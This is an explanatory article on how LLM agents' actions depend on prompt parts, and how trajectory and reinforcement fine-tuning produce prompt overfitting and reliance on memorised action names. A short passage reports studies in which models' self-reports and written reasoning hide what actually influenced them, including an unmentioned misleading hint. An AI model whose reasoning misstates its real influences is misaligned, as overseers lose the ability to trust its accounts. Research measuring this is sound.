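# Which parts of a prompt drive a language-model agent's actions, and how fine-tuning changes this

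## What an agent's prompt contains and how it leads to an action

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly reads a prompt and outputs an action. The prompt is ordinary text that usually contains a goal, a list of available actions or tools, a description of the current situation and some record of earlier steps. Software outside the model carries out each action and adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the agent completes the task or reaches its step limit. These agents write computer code, shop on websites, query databases and, in research settings, play text games about household chores.

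A language-model agent gets all its information about its current task from its prompt, so people who build or oversee agents want to know which parts of the prompt its decisions depend on. Two agents may call the same weather tool, one because the tool's description fits the request and the other because it has often seen the tool's name before. Renaming the tool would reveal the difference. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular kind of work, can make an agent rely more on either the description or the name, so many studies compare a model before and after it.

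### The parts of a prompt

In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained agents on text games about tidying a house. One of their prompts starts with the possible actions. The agent can close the fridge, the kitchen cupboard or the oven, or it can "take bottle of cold water from kitchen cupboard" or "take clean mug from dining table". The prompt then gives the goal, which is to clean the kitchen. The observation describes an empty fridge, an open cupboard containing the bottle, an empty oven, and a dining table that appears when a wall slides open, with the mug on top. The "Inventory" section says that the agent is carrying nothing. The prompt ends with "Next action of the agent:", and the model has to continue the text.

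These functional sections are the prompt parts. The goal defines success, the observation and inventory describe the current state, and the action list gives the available moves. The prompt does not state that cold water belongs in a fridge or that clean mugs belong in a cupboard. The model must bring that knowledge from its earlier training, so even a perfect account of how the prompt parts influence an action is incomplete. The observation also includes text that is irrelevant to the cleaning, in which the agent opens the wall by leaning on a secret button.

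Aissi and colleagues wrote this kitchen scene in five layouts, including one with the sections in a different order, one with opening and closing tags around each section, and one in running prose. Each layout is a prompt formulation, a template that turns the same goal and observation into text. They formally require that the best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions, can earn as much reward under any formulation as it could from the original goals and observations. An agent that had learned the task and nothing about the template would do equally well under all of them.

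Agents that use software tools read a more detailed action list. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that describes the environment and the task, and gives each action's name, description and calling format. These last three together form the interface. In each round the agent reads the prompt and the observations so far, then writes a call as text. The environment executes the call if it is valid and returns the next observation. The agent has to copy a tool's name correctly to use it, but a programmer could attach the same function to any other string.

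### From token probabilities to an action

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Turning this into a choice among five kitchen actions takes an extra step. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, weighed three options. The model can write freely, in which case someone must map whatever it writes onto an allowed action. Engineers can add a new output layer with one output per action. Or they can ask the model how probable each allowed action is as a continuation of the prompt. Carta and colleagues took the last route, which needs a separate computation for every action but works with any set of actions and keeps the language skills that the model already has. For an action with n tokens, the probability is a product:

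P(action | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on.

Every factor is below one, so long actions score lower simply for being long. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, met this problem in a cooking game, where "pick up the tomato" was the right move but had more tokens than "serve the dish". Their remedy divides the logarithm of the product by the action's length. Aissi and colleagues write the same correction as a power of 1/n and then divide by the sum over all allowed actions, so that the results add up to one:

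score(action) = P(action | prompt)^(1/n)

π(action | prompt) = score(action) / sum of the scores of all allowed actions

As a made-up example, suppose only two kitchen actions are allowed and every word is one token. The model gives each token of the short action a probability of 0.3 and each token of the long action a probability of 0.6.

| | "close oven" | "take clean mug from dining table" |
|---|---|---|
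| Number of tokens | 2 | 6 |
| Product of the token probabilities | 0.09 | 0.047 |
| Share if the products are normalised directly | 66% | 34% |
| Product to the power 1/n | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share after the length correction | 33% | 67% |

The correction reverses the preference, although neither the prompt nor the model has changed. The result also depends on whether length is counted in tokens or words. Tan and colleagues found that when a word splits into several tokens, the later ones are nearly certain once the first has appeared. In their game, "ch" had a probability of at most 20%, but "op" then followed with a probability of 90 to 99%. Averaging over tokens therefore scores such words too high. With 0.1 for "ch" and 0.95 for "op", "chop" scores about 0.31 per token but 0.095 per word. They preferred to divide by the number of words, and any study of why an agent selected an action depends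 on a similar convention.

Scoring also means that the list of possible actions is used in two ways. The model reads it as part of the prompt, and a filter outside the model uses it to allow only valid actions. Deleting the list from the prompt leaves the filter in place, so an agent may still choose sensibly.

Wording can shift these probabilities for reasons unrelated to the task. Tan and colleagues report that omitting the article, as in "pick up tomato", makes the token for the tomato extremely improbable, and that models favour words that the prompt repeats. They therefore recommend mentioning an action's nouns several times in the observation to encourage that action.

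Agents that call tools also have the option of calling none. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, handle this in two stages. They take the probability that the model writes the tokens which open a call, and multiply it by the probability of each tool's name, normalised over the tools in the prompt:

π(tool) = P(open a call) × P(tool's name | call opened) / sum of P(name | call opened) over all listed tools

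π(no call) = 1 − P(open a call)

One of their test items asks who founded Buddhism and where it began, and offers one tool for a religion's core beliefs and another for its origin. Suppose, for illustration, that the model opens a call with probability 0.9 and then gives the tools' names probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, which sum to 0.8. The beliefs tool then receives 0.9 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.225, the origin tool 0.675, and answering without a call 0.1. The formula doesn't correct for the length of a tool's name, because the product of the name's token probabilities is the chance that the model would write it. It also leaves out the call's arguments, such as which religion to look up, so it can give the right tool a high probability even when the call would be useless. It uses the probabilities at the moment of decision, after any reasoning the model has written. A part of the prompt may affect the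 choice directly or through that reasoning.

### Two kinds of fine-tuning

Trajectory fine-tuning is supervised training on recorded action sequences from a stronger agent. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 attempt most of the tasks in six environments, including household games, online shopping and databases, and write a short thought before each action. They then filtered the recordings by final reward, keeping only complete successes in five of the six environments. This left 1,866 trajectories from a pool of 35,341 task instructions. The smaller model, a version of Llama 2, receives the recorded prompt and learns to give the recorded next thought and action a higher probability. The training loss covers only the model's own output, so the model uses the prompt as context but isn't trained to predict it. The researchers mixed one part agent data with four parts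 general conversation because models trained on agent data alone did worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning trains an agent on rewards rather than on examples to copy. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), a second component called the critic estimates how much reward to expect from the current state, and the difference between the outcome and this estimate is the action's advantage. PPO also limits each update. With a limit of 0.2, raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value doesn't improve the training objective any further. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same question and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward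 from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation (*A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025). Four attempts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 receive advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the policy's gradient (*SENTINEL*, 2026).

### Why a fixed prompt can reward a shortcut

Neither GRPO nor trajectory fine-tuning measures how the agent chose its action. If two attempts call the correct weather tool, one by matching its description to the request and the other by recognising a familiar name, GRPO gives both the same reward and advantage. In trajectory fine-tuning, the target is the teacher's text, so two models that give this text the same probability have the same loss. Tajdini and colleagues make the same point about position, noting that if the correct tool is always in the same place in the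 list, a policy that chooses by position matches one that reads the descriptions. Choosing actions by familiar names or positions instead of by their descriptions in the prompt is an interface shortcut.

Ordinary testing does not expose this kind of shortcut, because it carries over to new tasks as long as the interface stays the same. Gu and colleagues observe that benchmarks often test agents under the same interface that produced their training data. A high score on unseen shopping requests is then compatible with either explanation. Fixed templates were a natural choice in early work. Carta and colleagues, for example, picked a single arbitrary template and expected the model to adapt to it during training. Too much adaptation leads to prompt overfitting, in which a trained agent earns clearly more reward under the prompt formulation it was trained on than under another with the same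 information.

The two rules earn the same reward only while they pick the same action on every training prompt, and they would sometimes pick different actions in a training set with misleading names or shuffled tools. Equal reward gives a model no reason to avoid the shortcut, but it doesn't show that the model will learn it. Experiments are needed to measure how far real agents rely on such shortcuts.

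### Three meanings of "attends to"

When people say that an agent "attends to" its goal or "ignores" an observation, they may mean any of three things. One is the network's attention weights, numbers that determine how strongly the processing of one token draws on each of the others. A large weight shows where the network drew information from at one step, but not whether the output would have been different without that information. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked with older recurrent networks and could move the weights in a film review to entirely different words and get practically the same prediction. Others replied that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation in every case. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises the dispute.

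The second meaning is influence on the output, which is how the action or its probability changes when part of the prompt changes. If the mug action keeps its 67% probability after someone replaces "clean the Kitchen" with an unrelated chore, the replacement had no influence on the choice, however large the attention weights on the goal are.

The third is the agent's own account of what it relied on, which is easy to obtain but unreliable. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compares models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they do. One of its tasks asks which component of the prompt would affect the output most if it were removed. Current models did better than a simple guess based on their overall tendencies, but scored far below the maximum. In one case, a short misleading statement added to a school mathematics problem changed the answer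 from 623 to 622 in nine of ten samples from GPT-5.5 and in all ten from Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet both models predicted that it would make no difference. Training improved such predictions, but a stronger model could still predict a weaker model's behaviour better than the weaker model could. This suggests that a correct self-report may rest on general knowledge of language models rather than on insight into the model's own workings.

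A model's written reasoning also may not show what influenced its decision. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint in a multiple-choice question. In 11.8% of them, the model did not mention the hint in its reasoning or its answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal state to reverse its decision about calling a tool, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

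Here, an agent's focus means influence in the second sense: how the effect on the chosen action is spread over the prompt parts.

### Ways of measuring influence

Rewording tests state the same goal and observation in different words and compare the agent's success. Renaming tests change only the labels of actions or tools, leaving their descriptions and effects alone. Ablation removes a piece of the prompt and measures how the action or its probability changes, while the replay method in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) adds the agent's history back one component at a time and records how much each addition raises the probability of the final action. Saliency methods use the model's gradients to estimate how sensitive that probability is to each token, which gives every token an attribution score. Faithfulness tests check these scores against the effect of actually changing the input.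 Other researchers examine the network's hidden states, attention weights and early signals of a coming tool call. Training experiments change the prompts an agent learns from, for instance by presenting equivalent tools under two interfaces and penalising the agent for treating them differently, and then test whether it depends less on the wording.

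## What happens when the whole prompt is reworded after training

Researchers can test how much an agent depends on its training template by training it under one prompt formulation, then running it under others without further training. Aissi and colleagues did this in two text games.

### The games, the formulations and the training

The kitchen scene comes from TWC-Medium, the household game. The agent has to put two or three objects where they belong in a room, which takes common sense about homes. The researchers chose this level of difficulty because untrained models solved 73 to 90% of the easy games. The other game, BabyAI-Text, puts the agent on a small grid with balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent always has the same six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. An observation lists positions, such as "You see a purple box 2 steps left", and the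 goal may be to go to that box. Common sense helps less here, and the agent has to explore and keep track of where things are.

Four formulations, P0 to P3, turn each situation into text. In the kitchen scene they differ as follows:

| | Order of the parts | Layout and wording |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | actions, goal, observation, inventory | one labelled line or paragraph for each part |
| P1 | goal, inventory, observation, actions | labelled as in P0 |
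| P2 | actions, goal, observation, inventory | an opening and a closing tag around each part, as in an XML file |
| P3 | actions, goal, observation, inventory | running prose with an introduction about a messy house |

The main experiments used Flan-T5 models with 78 million and 780 million parameters, and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. The researchers trained each model with PPO for 500,000 steps in each game, with five random seeds. An episode is a success if the agent reaches the goal. The agent chooses by scoring a list of allowed actions, so it can't write an invalid command, and any drop in success rate under a new prompt formulation comes from choosing worse actions.

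### The definition of prompt overfitting and where it comes from

Write R(π, P) for the reward that a policy π can expect when formulation P produces its prompts. Aissi and colleagues say that a policy trained under formulation Pᵢ shows prompt overfitting if there is another formulation Pⱼ in the set for which

R(π, Pᵢ) is significantly higher than R(π, Pⱼ).

Poor performance on a single formulation is enough to meet the definition, so the result depends on which formulations the researchers try. The definition also doesn't require a comparison with the model before training. A model that had always performed poorly on tagged text would meet it even if training hadn't widened the gap between formulations.

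The name comes from an older idea, observational overfitting, which *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studied in agents that see images or lists of numbers. Observational overfitting occurs when an agent overfits to the way a situation appears, although the rules of the environment stay the same. The paper's opening example is the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward grows as the character moves right. Maps of the pixels that mattered most to a trained agent highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the target reward on the training levels. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

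Song and colleagues describe what the agent sees as

φ(s) = h(f(s), g(s))

where s is the true state of the game, f(s) contains features that look the same in every level, g(s) contains features whose appearance varies from level to level, and h combines them. In a simple linear control problem, they show why training on one level can't settle which features the agent uses. Suppose that the correct action can be computed from f(s) alone or from g(s) alone. Then every mixture

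action = α × (action computed from f) + (1 − α) × (action computed from g)

is perfect on that level, whatever the value of α. Only α = 1 still works when g changes. For a one-step version of the problem, they prove that gradient descent from a random starting point always leaves some dependence on g.

This applies only partly to prompts. Sonic's timer changes as the game advances, so an agent can use it in place of the character's position. The tags in P2 are the same at every step, so they can't help an agent choose between the mug and the bottle. However, an agent can overfit to one way of reading the prompt, for instance by relying on the goal always coming after the action list.

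### Success under unfamiliar formulations

Before training, the two Flan-T5 models succeeded in at most 45% of TWC-Medium episodes under any formulation, and GPT-Neo in at most 20%. After training on P0 alone, both Flan-T5 models exceeded 90% under P0, and GPT-Neo came close to 85%. Some agents' success rates then fell by more than 30 percentage points when the formulation changed from P0 to the prose of P3 in TWC-Medium, or from P0 to the tags of P2 in BabyAI-Text. Agents trained on P1, P2 or P3 alone also did worse under the other formulations, so the effect isn't specific to P0.

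For the Flan-T5 models, Aissi and colleagues also report averages over all four formulations and use a chi-squared test to check whether the success rate differs between them, taking a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that it does.

| Model and game | Mean success, untrained | Mean success, trained on P0 | p-value, untrained | p-value, trained on P0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78M, TWC-Medium | 28% | 80% | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
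| 780M, TWC-Medium | 38% | 83% | 0.99 | 0.045 |
| 78M, BabyAI-Text | 25% | 38% | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 780M, BabyAI-Text | 41% | 63% | 0.99 | 0.0015 |

The 780M model provides the clearest evidence that training created the dependence on wording. It did about equally well under every formulation before training, but not after training on P0. The 78M model's performance already varied with wording before training, so PPO may not have caused all of the variation seen afterward. Even for the 780M model, equal scores before training don't prove that it understood every formulation equally well, because an agent that ignored its prompt and moved at random would also score about the same under each one.

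Much of the learning carried over. After training, the 78M model averaged 80% in TWC-Medium across P0, P1, P2 and P3. Even if it never failed under P0, it must have averaged at least 73% under the other three, far above its 28% before training. By the same calculation, we can only be sure that the 780M model averaged at least 51% on the unfamiliar formulations in BabyAI-Text, compared with 41% before training. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for image generators. When the prompts were paraphrased, a model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 0.92 to 0.81 on a test of following prompts, but it stayed well ahead of the untrained model, which rose from 0.58 to 0.63.

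Aissi and colleagues nevertheless call the effect of fine-tuning superficial, partly because of results on a quiz. On questions about which of several objects suits a chore, such as laundry detergent for washing clothes, training on P0 raised accuracy only from 48.7% to 49.0%. On questions about how many objects were in a place, accuracy rose from 8.8% to 13.4%. But the quiz questions are an unfamiliar kind of prompt, so the low scores could come from the wording as well as from missing knowledge.

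Larger models trained on P0 in TWC-Medium showed the same weakness:

| Trained on P0 | P0 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 2.7B | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |
| Llama 7B | 90% | 72% | 75% | 79% |

Both models succeeded in at least 72% of episodes under every formulation. The researchers don't report the models' scores before training, so it is unclear how much of each gap predates it.

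Rewording can also make an agent take unnecessary steps, which success rates don't measure. Aissi and colleagues show the steps that the 780M model, trained on P0, took on one task under each of the four formulations. It needed the fewest actions under P0. Under P2 it went back and forth between two actions four times before it found the right ones and reached the goal, and the episode still counted as a success. These prompts don't include earlier actions, so the agent could not tell from them that it was repeating itself. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how common such loops are.

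### Why the cause remains open

These experiments show that a trained agent's choices depend on how the prompt is written, but they can't show which part of the prompt matters because each formulation changes several things at once. P1 comes closest to a single change, but it moves three of the four parts of the kitchen prompt and puts quotation marks around the action names. P3 keeps P0's order but replaces the labels and adds an introduction, which includes advice P0 lacks, to "look for anything that is out of place". The formal condition on formulations permits this because a perfect policy wouldn't need the advice, but a real agent might do better because of it or worse because of the extra text.

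The drops in score have no obvious common cause. Llama 7B lost 18 points when the prompt was reordered and 11 when it was rewritten as prose, whereas Flan-T5 2.7B lost 4 and 19. These models differ in both architecture and size, so the reason for this difference isn't obvious. In BabyAI-Text, adding tags caused a large drop even though the parts of the prompt stayed in the same order.

To separate the causes, an experiment would need prompt formulations that differ in only one respect, such as the position of the goal, with the wording unchanged. Aissi and colleagues instead looked for evidence in gradient scores and hidden states.

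### Agents that call tools

The models in these games are small and old by current standards, and they choose from short lists of moves. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-7B, a more recent model that writes its own tool calls. The agent has twelve tools for answering questions about places in Beijing. To locate a place from its telephone number, for example, it has to look up the place's name and then use the name to find the coordinates. The researchers replaced real names and numbers with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory.

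They trained one copy on example tool sequences and another with GRPO, using 6,050 training examples, and tested both on 880 questions. They then had another language model rewrite the test questions in two ways. One version made the questions colloquial, indirect or vague, and the other surrounded them with irrelevant background. Two further tests left the questions unchanged. One changed a keyword in the call format, and the other changed the layout of the tools' results.

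| Accuracy | Untrained | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Reworded questions | 20.9% | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Irrelevant text added | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| New keyword in the call format | 31.8% | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| New layout of results | 29.3% | 82.2% | 90.5% |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning did best on the original questions but fell behind the supervised agent on both kinds of rewritten question. Whether reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to wording depends on the measure. Rewording lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points for the untrained model and 17 for the reinforcement-learning agent, but the untrained model kept 71% of its original accuracy while the reinforcement-learning agent kept 82%. Prompt overfitting is defined by the gap in reward, so the reinforcement-learning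 agent looks worse by that standard, although it answered far more of the reworded questions correctly than the untrained model did.

The supervised agent's score fell by only 4 points with rewording and 7 with irrelevant text. This stability came late in training, so testing at a single step could have been misleading. After 200 steps, the agent scored 66% on the original questions and 79% on the reworded ones, and it also made more tool calls on the reworded ones. After 400 steps, it scored 13 points lower on the reworded questions than on the originals, and by 600 steps that gap had shrunk to about 4 points.

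Neither kind of rewritten question is a clean test of prompt overfitting. Some of the vague questions leave out names or other details, so an agent may fail because it can't know what the user wants. Irrelevant text leaves the question answerable but adds a distraction, which is a different problem from a new template. Both tests also kept the same instructions and tool list, so most of the prompt remained familiar.

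The two format changes each lowered the trained agents' scores by less than one point. This is evidence that trained agents can tolerate some departure from their training format, but the changes were slight. In the published example of a new layout, the result "location: 116.35,40.22" became "location is 116.35,40.22". An agent's ability to handle this change is not a reason to expect that it could also handle a reordered prompt.

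### Training without much overfitting

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a model had overfitted to its training template and found that it had not. They trained a reranker, a small model that picks the most useful documents for a question. A separate language model, the reader, answers the question from those documents, and the reranker is rewarded based on the quality of the answer. During training, the reader always received the documents in the same template. The researchers then tried two other templates, one that called the documents "Text Snippets" and one that put the question before the documents.

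On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, training raised the share of exactly correct answers from 28.2% to 30.0% under the original template. Under the new templates, it rose from 28.4% to 29.9% and from 29.4% to 31.1%, so the gain was between 1.5 and 1.8 points in every case. But the templates are not part of the reranker's input. It scores each document from the question and the document's text, so it makes the same selection whichever template the reader gets. Wu and colleagues have shown that the reranker's selections remain useful to a reader with different instructions, which is a weaker result than showing that a trained model can handle new wording in its own input.

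Supervised training on a single instruction can make a model less sensitive to wording. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. It used one fixed instruction to train each model and tested each one on ten paraphrases it had not been trained on. Before training, the ranking quality of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the paraphrase. After training with a short instruction, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. Across two training instructions, the standard deviation over the paraphrases fell by 67 to 71% for this model and by 54 to 57% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

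An 8-billion-parameter model was already steady across rewordings before training, and training changed its spread by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. Training it with a longer, more detailed instruction left it reliably more sensitive to rewording than training it with the short one. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size from another family, showed no such difference.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings of Aissi and colleagues, because the two studies compare different things. Choi measured how much performance varied among unfamiliar instructions, without comparing them to the training instruction. A model could do equally well on all ten paraphrases and still do better on the instruction it trained with. Choi's second dataset, on product search, allows this to be checked because its ten test instructions include the two used for training. Accuracy under each of these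 two was 1.0 to 1.5 points higher when the model had trained on it than when it had trained on the other. This advantage for familiar wording is much smaller than the 30-point drops in the text games. The tasks are also very different. Choi's models make one decision between two fixed labels, while an agent in a text game makes a series of choices, and an early mistake changes the situations that follow.

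In the product-search data, the apparent effect of training on sensitivity to wording also depends on the scoring method. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its answer, sensitivity appeared to rise after training from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, sensitivity fell from 0.014 to 0.012 or stayed at 0.014. Invalid answers can't explain the difference, since more than 99% of the written answers were valid. Aissi and colleagues compare the probabilities of allowed actions, whereas Lv and colleagues let the agent write its calls, so the drops they report are not directly comparable in size.

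Averages can also hide changes in individual decisions. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four language models on ordinary language tasks and found that one wording is rarely the best or worst for every example. The interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variation in results on individual examples. An agent with the same success rate under two wordings may therefore fail on different tasks under each.

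## What happens when actions and tools are renamed

A renaming test changes only the names of the actions, whereas a new prompt formulation usually changes several things at once. An agent can carry on as before if it takes the names from the prompt, but it will make invalid calls if it has learned to write the old ones.

### How the renaming test works

Gu and colleagues built such a test on top of two existing benchmarks and called it PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation). One of its environments is TextCraft, a game about making items from Minecraft recipes. In the original prompt, the agent can "get" ingredients, look through its "inventory" and "craft" an item. In the synonym version these become "take", "bag" and "make", and in the symbol version they become "z1", "z2" and "z3". Software between the agent and the game replaces the names in the prompt and in all later observations.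 It also translates the agent's calls back to the original names, so the game itself never changes. If the agent writes an old name, the software rejects the call and returns an error.

Several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the original meaning, but some synonyms are unusual, such as "unseal" for opening a cupboard and "decant" for pouring. Replacing names with symbols can also remove information. Gu and colleagues say that every action keeps a detailed description, but the only explanation of "z1" in the TextCraft prompt is that the agent can "z1 an object (ingredients)" from the "z2" or the environment, so an agent has to guess the meaning from the rest of the sentence.

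Renaming might therefore make a task harder for any agent, and the test needs untrained agents for comparison. The size of the effect is

drop = score with original names − (score with synonyms + score with symbols) / 2

A positive number means the agent did worse after renaming. Gu and colleagues define the gap this way but reverse the sign in their results, so their tables show drops as negative numbers.

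### Agents before and after training

PIPE covers 16 environments, six from the benchmark AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. For the AgentGym environments, Gu and colleagues applied trajectory fine-tuning to four models, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion, and tested each one before and after. The scores of Qwen3-8B show how much the result depends on the environment:

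| Qwen3-8B | Untrained: original names | Untrained: synonyms | Untrained: symbols | Trained: original names | Trained: synonyms | Trained: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
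| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 46.8 | 58.2 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 79.6 | 84.2 |

In SciWorld, renaming lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 7.0 points before training and by 22.9 after it. The other three models lost between 4 and 7 points before training and between 21 and 31 afterward. Some of what Qwen3-8B learned still carried over to the new names. Training raised its score by 26 points under the original names, by 12 under the synonyms and by 9 under the symbols.

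ALFWorld gives the clearest comparison because Qwen3-8B scored about the same there before and after training, so a higher starting point can't explain the trained model's larger drop. Renaming the actions didn't lower the untrained model's score, but the trained model lost 14 points and ended up below the untrained one under both sets of new names. The trained Qwen3-14B also fell below its untrained version after renaming.

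In WebShop, almost all of the improvement remained after renaming. In BabyAI, the untrained control model gained 24 points when meaningless symbols replaced ordinary verbs, so new names can evidently shift a score for reasons unrelated to memorised names. The film and weather test sets are also small, with 20 tasks each, so a single task is worth five points.

The largest falls come from AgentBench, where Gu and colleagues tested AgentLM, the family of Llama 2 models from AgentTuning. On AgentBench's version of WebShop, AgentLM-13B (listed as 14b in one of the paper's tables) fell from 61.2 to 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols. The 7B and 70B models also fell, to below 3. GPT-3.5, which is not known to have been trained on the AgentTuning trajectories, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols.

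Trajectory fine-tuning isn't necessary for a collapse, however. GPT-5-mini scored 36.2 under the original WebShop names and 34.2 under the synonyms, but only 1.25 under the symbols. On AgentGym's version of WebShop, its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either kind of new name. OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it was trained on similar tasks. Trajectory fine-tuning also doesn't always cause a collapse. On AgentBench's database tasks, the two smaller AgentLM models did at least as well after renaming as before, while AgentLM-70B fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and 13.3 with symbols. The before-and-after tests on AgentGym can separate the effect of training from that of the underlying model, but the AgentBench results can't, because Gu and colleagues did not run the original Llama 2 models.

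### How small a change is enough

Changing a single preposition in an action's wording can disrupt a trained agent. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on two published collections of agent trajectories, AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, which both include ALFWorld. They then reworded ALFWorld's actions and adjusted the game to accept the new wording. The table gives the share of 134 tasks that each agent completed.

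| Change to the instructions | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Trained on AgentGym | Trained on Agent-FLAN | Trained on AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 61.9% | 67.2% | 44.8% |
| "with" becomes "using" in the clean, heat and cool actions | 23.1% | 29.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 24.6% | 49.2% | 51.4% | 51.5% |
| "take … from …" becomes "from … take …" | 17.9% | 32.8% | 27.6% | 54.5% |
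| No space between an item's name and its number | 17.9% | 38.8% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The Agent-FLAN model scored 46 points lower when "with" was changed to "using", which put it slightly below the general-purpose Llama. Its progress score, which gives credit for intermediate steps, fell only from 79.7 to 58.8, so it still got partway through many tasks. An agent that can find a mug but can't issue a valid cleaning command would produce this pattern.

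Fu and colleagues' published averages include a fifth variant, a different experiment in which they retrained the models without any ALFWorld data. Over the four wording changes alone, the agents trained on AgentGym and Agent-FLAN average 37.5% and 38.2%, respectively.

Gu and colleagues noticed that an Agent-FLAN model lost little in most AgentBench environments after renaming, and suggested that this may be because its training data was designed to separate format from reasoning. But the model had scored 0 on ALFWorld and 2.5 on knowledge-graph questions before any renaming, so those scores could hardly fall. On WebShop, its score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols. Given this result and the ALFWorld falls in Fu and colleagues' test, there is little reason to think that the Agent-FLAN data protects against renaming.

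The AgentRefine model performed consistently under every change. Its training data consists of invented environments and includes recordings in which an agent makes a mistake and then corrects it. Fu and colleagues credit these corrections for the model's robustness, but in their own comparison the amount of data mattered more. With 8,000 training examples, a model trained on corrections scored between 40% and 57% across the four changes, and one trained without them scored between 39% and 54%. Halving the data to 4,000 examples lowered scores to between 13% and 42%. A simpler reason for the model's stability is that it never trained on ALFWorld, so it had no ALFWorld phrases to fall back on.

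### Old names after error messages

When an environment with renamed actions rejects a call, the error message includes the name to use instead. In one WebShop task from PIPE, the prompt listed "find" and "press" as the valid actions. The trained agent tried to select an option with "click", and the reply was "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead." It used "click" again for the next option and got the same reply. In an ALFWorld task, another trained agent kept writing "go to" after the environment's feedback had given "navigate to" as the action to use. Gu and colleagues call these legacy calls and counted them for every model in the AgentGym environments.

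In SciWorld, the trained Gemma3-4B made 13.2 legacy calls (calls that use an action's original name) per task when actions were renamed to synonyms and 14.3 when they were renamed to symbols, up from 0.15 and 0.01 before training. Trained Qwen3-8B made 3.7 and 6.7, up from practically none. These counts are more direct evidence of memorised names than the scores, because a score can fall for many reasons, but an untrained model almost never writes an original SciWorld name by accident.

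The results are mixed in one environment, SQLGym, where the agent writes database queries. Here the label that opens a block of code changes from "sql" to a synonym, "query", or a symbol, "z". With the synonym, the untrained Gemma3-4B used the old label 6.9 times per task, and training reduced this to 0.4. Training also made the old label rarer for Gemma3-12B, but more common for both Qwen3 models. With the symbol, Qwen3-8B's use of it rose from 0.8 times per task to 9.6. "Sql" is the usual label in ordinary programming text, so a model can bring a fixed habit of using it from earlier training, and trajectory fine-tuning doesn't always strengthen that habit.

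Legacy calls account for only part of the lost reward. In WebShop, the trained Gemma3-4B made 4.0 legacy calls per task with synonyms and scored 50.6. With symbols it made 0.09 and scored 75.0, so it adopted the meaningless names more easily than the similar ones. In ALFWorld it also made fewer legacy calls with symbols than with synonyms (2.1 against 5.5), but scored lower (4.5 against 10.5). The agent must often have failed there in some other way, for example by using a valid new name for the wrong purpose.

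### Offering both names at once

To measure preference separately from success, Gu and colleagues gave agents both names for every action. The prompt presents the old name and its synonym as equivalent, and either one works. Interface Reliance compares how often the agent uses each:

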